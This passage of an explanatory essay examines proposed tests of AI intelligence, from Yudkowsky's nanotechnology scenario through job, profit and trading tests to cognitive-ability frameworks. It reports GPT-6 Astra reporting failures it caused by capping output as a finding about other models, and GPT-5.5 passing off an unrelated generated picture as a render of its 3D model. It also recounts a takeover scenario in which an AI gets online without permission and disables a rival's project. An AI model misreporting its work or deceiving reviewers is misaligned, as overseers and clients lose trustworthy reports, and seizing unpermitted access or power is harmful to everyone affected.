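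Natural selection is also a slow and limited design process. If a mutation raises an organism's reproductive success by a fraction *s*, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large, takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. It has only about a 6% chance of spreading that far, and otherwise dies out.

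Changes that help only in combination are even harder for evolution to produce. Suppose an adaptation needs five genes, each present in a tenth of the population. Only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so selection can rarely favor the combination. The giraffe has a nerve shaped by this kind of problem. It connects the brain to the throat by running down the neck, around the main artery from the heart and back up, about fifteen feet in all. The route was direct in fish, but no series of individually useful mutations leads to a shorter one in giraffes.

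These examples show that there is room for improvement, but not how much of it anyone could achieve. Drexler's designs would put atoms directly into place and use far stiffer materials than protein. One of his gears has only about 3,500 atoms, compared with more than 100,000 in a ribosome, and the supplement predicts that factories of this type would double every hour. No organism is built like that, so algae are not proof that such factories would work, and the evidence comes from calculations. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, for example, calculated that an artificial blood cell with diamond walls would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. The supplement concedes that his exact design might fail but argues that engineers need only one design that works. That is a good reason to expect success eventually, but little evidence that it could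 come within a week. The supplement's claim that a superintelligence could work the technology out is only a "best guess".

### From a story to a criterion

The scenario becomes a criterion of intelligence only when combined with criterion H, Yudkowsky's October 2008 requirement that a definition of intelligence give very high marks to a builder of nanotechnology. Together they imply that a machine that gets from protein design to rapid infrastructure is highly intelligent. A machine that doesn't do this may still be intelligent, since it may lack the opportunity or the wish. Yudkowsky himself warns against inferring what an AI would choose to do from what it could do, an error he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy.

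The chapter does call rapid infrastructure a "key threshold" in one place, but there the threshold decides a race between two AIs that might be almost equally intelligent. One AI solves protein folding three days before its rival, gets nanotechnology six hours before it, and can use those hours to disable the rival's project.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, comes closer to a threshold of ability. It lists several pivotal capabilities, including quickly self-replicating infrastructure, strong mastery of biology and molecular nanotechnology. It treats having enough engineering skill to develop any one of them as a mark of an "advanced agent", its term for the powerful AI that alignment theory is about. This test is better than the 2008 story because it does not depend on one route, but it is harder to apply because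 a machine could have the skill for some time before it built anything.

In 2022 Yudkowsky gave the scenario more weight in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He presents it as a "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI could defeat humanity, meaning that a real one could do at least this well. In this version, the finished machinery copies itself using sunlight and elements from the air. He remarks that since the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, he has heard less from critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding.

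He gives incomplete support for the big step from an imaginable pathway to a lower bound. The detailed analyses he cites of what nanotechnology could physically do set a minimum for the machines' performance, but they don't show how long a mind would need to invent them. The 2025 supplement depends less on the nanotechnology scenario. It still predicts that a superintelligence would find some technology at least as powerful, but it says the book's argument would stand without nanotechnology, and the book's takeover story does not use it.

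### What an exam leaves out

Building nanotechnology has some advantages over an exam as a test of intelligence. Exam candidates may have seen the answers beforehand, but nobody has the answers for molecular nanotechnology, so a machine cannot have memorised them. Developers also often train an AI by letting it attempt a task an enormous number of times, but *AGI Ruin* points out that a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would cost too much. A machine that succeeded would therefore have had to apply what it learned on cheaper tasks to one it had never practised.

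The AI would also have to combine abilities from different fields: biochemistry for the first design, some understanding of people and suppliers to get the molecules made, and engineering to turn a crude machine into a better one. The attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these, unlike an exam, where high marks in one subject can make up for a zero in another.

Suppose the work has five steps and a machine has an 80% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is about 33%. If it can find a second, independent way to do every step, its chance at each rises to 96% and its chance of finishing to about 82%. Yudkowsky compares this to breaking into a computer by combining several minor weaknesses to gain full control. If one path is blocked, the intruder tries another. A system with only one method for each step has no alternative when that method fails, however good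 it is at the method.

The AI in the story also has no hands, so it has to act through people. *AGI Ruin* distinguishes an AI with permission to build a nanosystem from one that must also get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to help. A tester would presumably grant permission, since nobody should want to reward a machine for deceiving people. The AI would still need much of the same skill, because it would have to write instructions that technicians could follow, notice when the technicians had misread them, and interpret the laboratory results.

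Finally, the search is open-ended. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes an older definition from the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, that intelligence is the power to quickly find an adequate solution in an apparently immense search space. Protein design fits this definition well because the number of possible sequences is astronomical. The later stages are even more open-ended because nobody has listed the options, so the machine first has to decide what kind of thing to look for.

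### Turning the feat into a test

The story is still far from a usable test. Of the five things a criterion must specify, the task seems the clearest, but someone must still decide whether the machine has to start with proteins. Requiring proteins would penalise a machine that finds a better way, and Yudkowsky wanted a definition to respect that sort of shortcut. If any route is allowed, a machine could modify an alga to grow a useful new material. That might well count as mastery of biology on Arbital's list, but it would not complete the hardest stages of the 2008 story.

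Yudkowsky is vaguer about resources, and gives no budget or limit on computing power. The AI in his story has an internet connection, some means of getting a person to help, laboratories that deliver within days and all of published science. It also starts with ribosomes, which took evolution a very long time to produce. His week is hard to use as a time limit because it depends on the millionfold speed-up. A machine that thought only a hundred times faster than a person would get about two subjective years out of a week. If it took a decade to succeed, it might still have used its thinking time far more efficiently than the machine in the story.

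The pass mark needs the most work, and the Feynman Grand Prize, which the Foresight Institute announced in 1995, shows how specific one can be. The winner must build a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale device that adds 8-bit numbers. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the arm must fit inside a cube 100 nanometres across and move on command to a series of positions anywhere within a 50-nanometre cube. According to the Usenet post *Feynman Grand Prize comments* (Hal, 1996), it must also be accurate to a tenth of a nanometre, about the size of an atom, and entrants must make 32 copies of each device. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* page lists the $250,000 prize as still unclaimed.

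Requiring 32 copies guards against a single lucky success, but a winner might still have no means of building on a large scale, because neither device has to build anything, let alone copy itself. A tester could check for that ability by setting an amount and a deadline. Growing from a millionth of a gram to a tonne would take about forty days at one doubling a day, and less than two days at the supplement's rate of one doubling an hour. A machine that produced the first millionth of a gram and then stalled would fail this test, even though making that much would be historic.

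The judge would have to work out who did the thinking. A technician who mixes vials as instructed adds nothing to the design, but a chemist who quietly corrects a mistake in it may have supplied the step that mattered. The judge would therefore need a full record of what the AI asked for and what people changed. It would also help to have a second team attempt the same task with the same equipment and money but no AI. If that team got almost as far, most of the credit would belong to the laboratory.

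## Economic tests: jobs, profits and trading

Yudkowsky put making money on the stock market among achievements too ordinary to show what a superintelligence could do. Ordinary achievements are more useful for recognising human-level intelligence, because people already do the work and testers can compare a machine with a known standard.

Economic tests also give judges a reason to be careful. A client who pays for a faulty floor plan loses money, whereas an interrogator in Turing's game loses nothing by mistaking a machine for a person. Outsiders can check some of the results without access to the machine, because companies publish accounts and governments publish figures on wages and growth. Economic tests also tend to exclude outputs that are improbable but useless, such as a string of ten million zeros, because people rarely pay for them.

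Economic tests, like nanotechnology tests, are hard to prepare for by memorising answers. Tomorrow's share prices, for example, are not in any model's training data. The startup Nof1 explains in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that it chose to test models on financial markets because many models already score well on fixed tests from memory.

The main weakness of these tests is that wages, profits and growth also depend on things other than how clever the worker is, such as what the law allows, how quickly customers change their habits, and what competitors charge. These factors affect some economic tests much more than others.

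### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test with a test of whether AI programs can perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, as MIRI recounts. He later clarified that a machine only needs the capability to automate economically important jobs, whether or not anyone actually automates them. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

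The number of jobs that machines have taken is a poor guide to what machines can do. A hospital may need a doctor to read scans because the law requires a doctor's signature, and a company may keep its accountants because changing its software would cost too much. Conversely, a manager who has to cut costs may find it convenient to blame AI. S&P Global surveyed companies about AI adoption and headcount, and subtracted the share reporting fewer employees from the share reporting more. The result for the past year was −5 points, whereas an earlier report had found a neutral to slightly positive effect. The figure shows the overall direction of the changes companies reported, but not how many jobs were lost or how well machines did the work.

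How people use the system also matters, so one office might cut staff while another with the same model does not. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment trends across occupations were correlated with the use of AI to automate work but not with its use to assist workers.

MIRI suggests measuring a machine's capability by listing economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and having the machine sit them all. For a lorry driver, the exam would be the written and driving parts of the US commercial licence test. MIRI admits that this is a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass exams for a long list of jobs. But many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and a machine with general intelligence, fast thinking and near-perfect memory could presumably train itself much faster.

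Vocational exams are designed for humans, so they can leave out abilities that almost any adult has. A driving examiner, for example, does not need to check whether a candidate can phone a customer to explain a late delivery. A machine could pass the exam and still lack one of these abilities.

The tester also has to require a single system that can learn. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best special-purpose programs and is superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most. If the list of jobs is fixed, such a system could pass every test and still be unable to do a job that isn't on it. Testers could prevent this by choosing jobs at random after the machine is finished, or by inventing a new job that it has to learn.

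### Most work, or most work at a desk

The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages. Whether an AI passes may depend on which is meant, since an hour of a surgeon's work costs far more than an hour of a cleaner's. Looking after one's own children presumably does not count, though the same work counts when a nursery charges for it.

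Changes in price also make the definition unstable. Suppose people spend $100 on work, including $60 on tasks that a machine does better than any person. The machine meets the definition. Its owners then rent it out cheaply and the price of those tasks falls by 90%, so people now spend $6 on them and $40 on everything else. The machine is now better than people at only 13% of the work by value, so it no longer meets the definition. In practice, people would buy more of the cheaper tasks, so their share of spending would fall less than this. A tester can avoid the problem by using a list of tasks and prices from before the machine arrived.

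METR's definition covers only non-physical work, so the tester doesn't have to decide whether clumsy robot hands should count against an AI's intelligence. But it refers to AI that "automates" the work, which raises the same difficulty as counting lost jobs. METR expects the effect on employment to depend partly on adoption rates and regulatory barriers, so it makes sense to read the definition as referring to what AI could do.

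METR also includes complex projects that last months, but most of the evidence so far concerns tasks that take hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates for its own research work. In October 2026, AI agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The improvement is fast, but eight hours is about a twentieth of a working month.

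The business professor Ethan Mollick sets a lower threshold in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He judges that Claude Fable 5.2, from the AI company Anthropic, is "almost" there, with important gaps in many areas. Mollick points out that his definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve. A model could therefore be close to AGI by his definition but well short of it by METR's.

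### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in 2023 that testers give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to find out what sells, design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising. A person could still open the bank account and sign the papers. Suleyman meant the test to detect a stage short of AGI, at which an AI can do complicated tasks in the world with little supervision.

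Suleyman's test measures whether one system can combine many commercial skills over months, and anyone can check the result on a bank statement. But a machine could reach $1 million with no business sense. A gambler who bets $100,000 at fair odds until it has either gone or grown tenfold succeeds one time in ten, however he places the bets. The rules exclude casinos, but spending the whole budget on a toy that might become a craze is a similar gamble. If a thousand machines tried and a hundred succeeded, the successes would be no evidence of skill. Three successes in three attempts by one machine would be much stronger evidence, because the gambler would manage that only one time in a thousand.

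Competition can distort the result in the other direction, by making an able machine fail. The first machine to spot a neglected product can sell it at a good margin. If ten thousand sellers use copies of that machine, they will all spot the same product and drive the margin down. Most of the copies will fail, even though each is as able as the first. A platform that bans automated sellers would make all of them fail, regardless of their intelligence.

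Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a smaller version of the task. He told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments are funding or designing, before the projects go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with proposed prices. This is much of the work Suleyman had in mind, but it doesn't count toward his test until the newsletter has sales.

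### Growth of 10% a year

METR also lists definitions based on profits of $100 billion and on world economic growth of 10% a year. The growth definition comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. At that rate, the world economy would double in just over seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. No single company could fake such growth, and a broad rise in output would show that AI was useful for far more than a few showcase tasks.

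Economic growth is a poor measure of intelligence. China's economy grew by around 10% a year for long periods without AI, as its people moved into more productive work and adopted technology that already existed elsewhere. The same growth rate across the whole world would be much harder to explain without AI, but a very capable AI might not produce it for a long time.

Suppose desk work makes up 40% of the cost of everything people buy and an AI starts doing all of it for nothing. Even if every displaced worker moved straight into other work, and people kept buying the same mix of things, output could rise by at most two-thirds, because the remaining 60% of the work would still need doing. That increase is equal to a little over five years of 10% annual growth. If laws, building permits or a shortage of electricians stretched the change over thirty years, the AI would add less than 2% a year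 to output.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows 12 broad indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence that it was. This is weak evidence about what the best models could do that month, because new abilities don't affect growth figures until people put them to use.

### Models at real work

Employers can measure capability more directly by giving a model the work they give their staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background information as a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

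In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch applies to its employees. The researchers still count every task as failed, because they would have rejected the work or sent it back if a colleague had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

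Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping a solved task is sensible, but it lowers the average. A reader who saw only the 65% would underestimate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Falling prices can make a capable machine fail OpenAI's definition for much the same reason.

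In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault when they have to check their own work.

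OpenAI's figures rank the same two models in the opposite order. The company puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Fable's score covers 113 tasks and Astra's 122, but that gap is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement with Epoch. More likely, the two tests measure different strengths, so an employer would have to try both models on its own work.

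### Work that clients had paid for

The Remote Labor Index is even closer to a market test. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project, and count the project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

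When the index came out, the best AI system automated 6 of the projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 automated 38, or 15.8%, less than a year later. The AI had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out.

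The budget for Fable 5 was $150 a project, a quarter of the average price. Most attempts fail, so if every project used the whole budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950. Somebody would also have to check which results were acceptable. At those prices, a client who wanted finished work would often do better to hire the freelancer.

AI had difficulty telling good work from bad. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set its strictness to match human verdicts on older models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. One job called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not come from the 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. Some paying clients would not open it, so payment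 is weaker evidence of good work than it seems.

The index also complicates METR's requirement about long projects. Overall, models did not succeed less often on jobs that had taken professionals longer, though they do in some fields, such as coding. They failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A tester therefore can't use a model's record on eight-hour jobs to predict how it would do on one that takes a month.

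### Simulated workplaces and partial credit

Real clients are slow and expensive to recruit, so some testers simulate a workplace instead. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, published one such test, GDPx, in November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes assignments in 11 fields with a default limit of eight hours each. In one example, the model works on a mock deal in which an investment fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and it must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. OpenAI's older test, GDPval, put all the necessary details in the prompt, which removed a large part of the job.

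The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the GDPx tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, adds that every model scored zero in law. It also says that safety filters, which stop a model from helping with certain dangerous requests, lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without the three affected fields (cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment), GPT-6 Astra comes first. Anyone measuring intelligence should distinguish between tasks a model can't do and tasks it isn't allowed to do, though an employer may not care about the difference.

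The results of a test by Google DeepMind and the evaluation company Artificial Analysis look much better. Its 200 tasks come from 83 occupations, and each task would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. In one, the AI checks the plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building for doors and windows that do not match. Fable 5.2 came first with 56.6%. But Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) explains that this is the average weighted share of the harder requirements that the model met, not the share of projects it finished without a mistake.

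Scores of 12% and 56.6% conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a job has ten requirements and a machine has an 82% chance of meeting each, about Fable 5.2's average at Epoch. If the chances are independent, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. The higher score is useful to someone who will correct the work anyway, but the lower one matters more for the employment test, since a machine that always leaves something for a person to fix has not taken over the job.

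### A small edge, repeated many times

Trading avoids most of these difficulties of judgement because the result is a sum of money, with no client to fool and no list of requirements to weigh. A trader also has to outperform other people who are trying hard to win. But trading can reward a very narrow ability.

A hypothetical program bets on whether a price will rise or fall. It wins one stake when it is right, loses one when it is wrong, and is right 51% of the time. In 10,000 bets, it can expect 5,100 wins and 4,900 losses, a gain of 200 stakes. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far luck moves the total, is about 100 stakes, because each bet has a standard deviation of about one stake and, for independent bets, the total's standard deviation grows with the square root of their number. A loss over the whole run would require a result more than two standard deviations below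 average, which happens about 2% of the time.

| Number of bets | Expected gain, in stakes | Standard deviation, in stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The program's results are hard to distinguish from coin tossing after 100 bets, but after a million it is almost certain to be well ahead. All its profit might come from one weak regularity, such as a certain price tending to recover after a sharp fall. The program needs no concept of a company and could not do any other job, so it is as much a special-purpose system as a chess computer.

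A small edge is also easy to lose. The expected gain on each bet is 2% of the stake, so a 2% fee would eliminate it. If many bets depend on the same event, their results are no longer independent, and luck affects the total much more than the table suggests. Other traders may also notice the pattern and trade on it until it disappears.

### How long it takes to rule out luck

Investors often describe a trading record by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly returns. Someone who beats the safe return by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is a good long-run record.

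To see whether luck could explain the record, a statistician asks how uncertain the average is. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so after some number of years it equals the yearly standard deviation divided by the square root of that number. Dividing the average return by this uncertainty gives a figure called t:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

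A common rule of thumb is to take a record seriously once its t-statistic reaches 2, since a trader with no skill would do that well only about once in forty tries. Reaching 2 takes four years with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and sixteen years with a ratio of 0.5. A trader with a ratio of 1 would have a t-statistic of about 0.3 after a one-month contest and about 0.2 after a two-week contest. To reach 2 in two weeks, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 10.

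If the program that wins 51% of its bets makes its 10,000 bets within a year, its Sharpe ratio is about 2 and it reaches t = 2 within that year. An investor who studies whole industries and makes five large investments a year could need much longer, even with better judgement. This makes trading an awkward test of general intelligence, because skill is quickest to prove in the kind of trading that needs the least understanding of the world.

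### Contests with real money

In 2025, Nof1 began a series of contests called Alpha Arena to test whether a large language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. In the first season, six models each received $10,000 to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. They had the same prompts and only numerical data, and no person intervened. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that four of the six had lost money after just over two weeks. ChatGPT lost 63% of its money.

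ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes four later contests, in which eight systems traded US technology stocks for two weeks at a time, again with $10,000 each. Most of them lost money. They traded too much and made very different decisions when given identical instructions.

AIgazine reports that one entry, Grok 4.20 from Elon Musk's xAI, turned $10,000 into $14,673 in the two weeks to 3 December 2025. This 47% gain is weak evidence of skill because it was the best result among many. The models had $320,000 between them, or 32 accounts of $10,000 each. The best of 32 independent results is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. If luck alone gave each account's return a standard deviation of 23%, the best account would typically gain about 47%. This is only a rough guide, because real accounts in the same market do not move independently.

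In *Zero alpha*, Ross compares the models' final profits with the range of results from simulated traders that acted at random. None of the models did better than random. He adds that the organisers were open about the limits of what their contest could show.

Two weeks is too short a period for Grok's gain to prove skill or for the heavy losses to prove a lack of it. The contests are more useful as evidence about behaviour. Losing 63% in two weeks requires taking very large risks, and frequent trading incurs fees whether or not the forecasts are good. Both behaviours are visible even in a short contest. They are good reasons not to trust a model with one's savings, and they also suggest poor judgement, since the model could probably explain why both are mistakes if asked.

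Newer models may well trade better, but they will also need long records to show it unless their edge is enormous. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, criticise earlier studies for covering short periods and few assets, and propose a permanent contest that runs in real time across several markets. The contest would eventually produce long enough records, but by then the companies would probably have replaced the models several times, so a four-year record would describe a model that hardly anyone still used.

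### Making money by any route

All these contests confine the machine to trading, which is arguably a poor test of how well it can make money, because trading profits tend to be self-limiting. A trader who knows that a $10 share will soon be worth $20 can buy only so many before the purchases push the price towards $20. A machine twice as clever therefore cannot expect to make twice as much from the same share. It can look for other mispriced shares, but the more money it has, the more its trades move the prices.

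The largest gains usually come from founding a company around a new product. A machine free to make money in any way would have reason to do the same, and it would need a much wider range of abilities. It would have to notice what people lack, design something that works, persuade staff and investors to join, and change its plans when customers behaved unexpectedly. This version of the test resembles Yudkowsky's because it fixes the goal and allows any shortcut.

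Unrestricted money-making can draw on very broad abilities, but passing such a test does not show that the machine used them. A narrow trading program can earn a fortune before it runs out of opportunities, so a threshold of $1 million or even $100 million would not exclude it. The tester has to look at how the machine made the money, or require it to succeed in several unrelated businesses. A company also takes years to grow, and so many things affect whether it succeeds that one success is weak evidence of the founder's ability.

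Complete freedom also allows fraud. A trader can bet against a company's shares, publish damaging claims about the company, and profit when the price drops. If the claims are true, the trader has found something out and may have helped other investors, but if they are false, the profit comes from deception. Although either may take intelligence, the argument for economic tests was that they reward work people value. To keep that advantage, a tester has to exclude fraud and accept that some failures will come from obeying the rules.

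### Who sets the prices

Yudkowsky objects in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that market prices are only as sensible as the hedge funds and others who set them. This objection applies to every test that counts money, and it is strong against trading. A trader's profit depends on how many mistakes other people make, so a mediocre machine could get rich by trading against incompetent people. If brilliant machines filled the market, they would correct nearly every price, and a typical one would do no better than the market as a whole. Its profits would fall although its intelligence had not changed. Given a long enough record, trading profit can therefore help to rank traders who compete at the same time, but it does not measure how intelligent any of them is.

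This objection is weaker against the employment test. If the question is whether a machine can do work that people pay each other to do, ordinary clients' judgement is a reasonable standard, even though some will accept a fake picture of a bathroom. A tester can use many clients and bring in experts where clients are easy to fool. Some faults also become apparent over time, such as leaks in a badly designed roof.

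Prices are least reliable as a measure of intelligence far from the human range. Yudkowsky notes that the market evidence on what intelligence is worth covers only differences between people, and asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. A chimpanzee and an earthworm would both earn nothing, even though the chimpanzee is more intelligent. Prices could also mislead for machines far more intelligent than people. If a machine designed a material that no existing factory could use, buyers might offer very little for it, and engineers would learn more about the designer by measuring the material's strength and weight than by looking up its price.

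## Tests of cognitive breadth and of learning

A tester can examine a machine's abilities directly, much as a psychologist examines a person's, instead of looking at what the machine earns or builds. People who favour this approach argue that effects on the world depend too much on money, access and permission, so a capable machine may have little effect and a limited one may have a large effect. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) refuse to equate AGI with profit because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

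### Levels of AGI

The current approach began with Levels of AGI, a framework that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) published at Google DeepMind. They reviewed nine earlier formulations, including the Turing test, OpenAI's charter and Suleyman's $100,000 challenge, and drew six principles from them. One, which Nilsson's employment test shares, is to judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. Another is that a system must be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask for help, while physical skills make it more general but are not required.

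The framework rates performance separately from generality. The examples are from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
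| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A general system is rated at a given level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so testers compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent, literate adults. This makes "Competent AGI", which requires reaching the 50th percentile of skilled adults, more demanding than it sounds. A typical accountant is at the 50th percentile of accountants but far below that of translators or radiologists, and probably nobody meets the standard across most cognitive work.

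Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do.

One of their examples shows that the percentiles are hard to apply consistently. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but their own rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also finds that the percentiles need further specification, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework has five levels of performance above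 zero but treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five levels of generality as well.

### Ten faculties and a human baseline

DeepMind's second framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is closer to an exam than its first. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, use combinations of the basic eight.

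The testing has three stages:

1. Give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions it has not seen and an independent auditor.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles. The comparison group is now ordinary adults, whereas the 2023 framework used people skilled at each task, so a "50th percentile" means different things in the two frameworks.

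Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This understates the result, because far fewer than half of people would beat the median in all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. The real share is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. But even if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten.

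The framework includes profiles of hypothetical systems only. Few good tests exist for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. In DeepMind's announcement, Burnell and Kelly (2026) opened a contest to build the missing tests.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* gives scores for real models. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research on intelligence tests. The main method was factor analysis, which identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well and treats each group as a sign of a shared ability.

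The framework covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% and divided into narrower ones. For on-the-spot reasoning, for example, four of the ten points are for induction, two each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the one for adaptation, so it scored 7%. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player is told only whether each choice was right and has to work out the rule from that.

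| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

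People grade the models by hand, using the best tests available at the time. A model usually has to do well on a particular set of questions to earn a point, but that alone is not enough, which makes the score harder to inflate by training on the questions. However, two graders can disagree on the score.

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project's website in August 2026. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so the 57% figure does not show what current systems can do.

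### What a total can hide

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with the same gap could still total 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a kind of amnesia. It would start each session of a weeks-long project from scratch. Because the total can hide such a gap, they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside it. DeepMind's profiles are preferable for the same reason.

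A stricter remedy is to require a minimum in every ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities and sets a threshold for each family. But a brilliant scholar who is deaf would fail a minimum for auditory processing. A tester who sets minimums needs a reason to think each ability is indispensable to intelligence, and the case is much stronger for long-term memory than for hearing.

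Researchers also disagree about what counts as having an ability. Models make up for poor long-term memory by keeping a lot of text in their context window, and for unreliable recall by searching. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't tell where the model ends and the tools begin. They concede that the same model then looks more intelligent in a better harness, meaning the software and tools around it.

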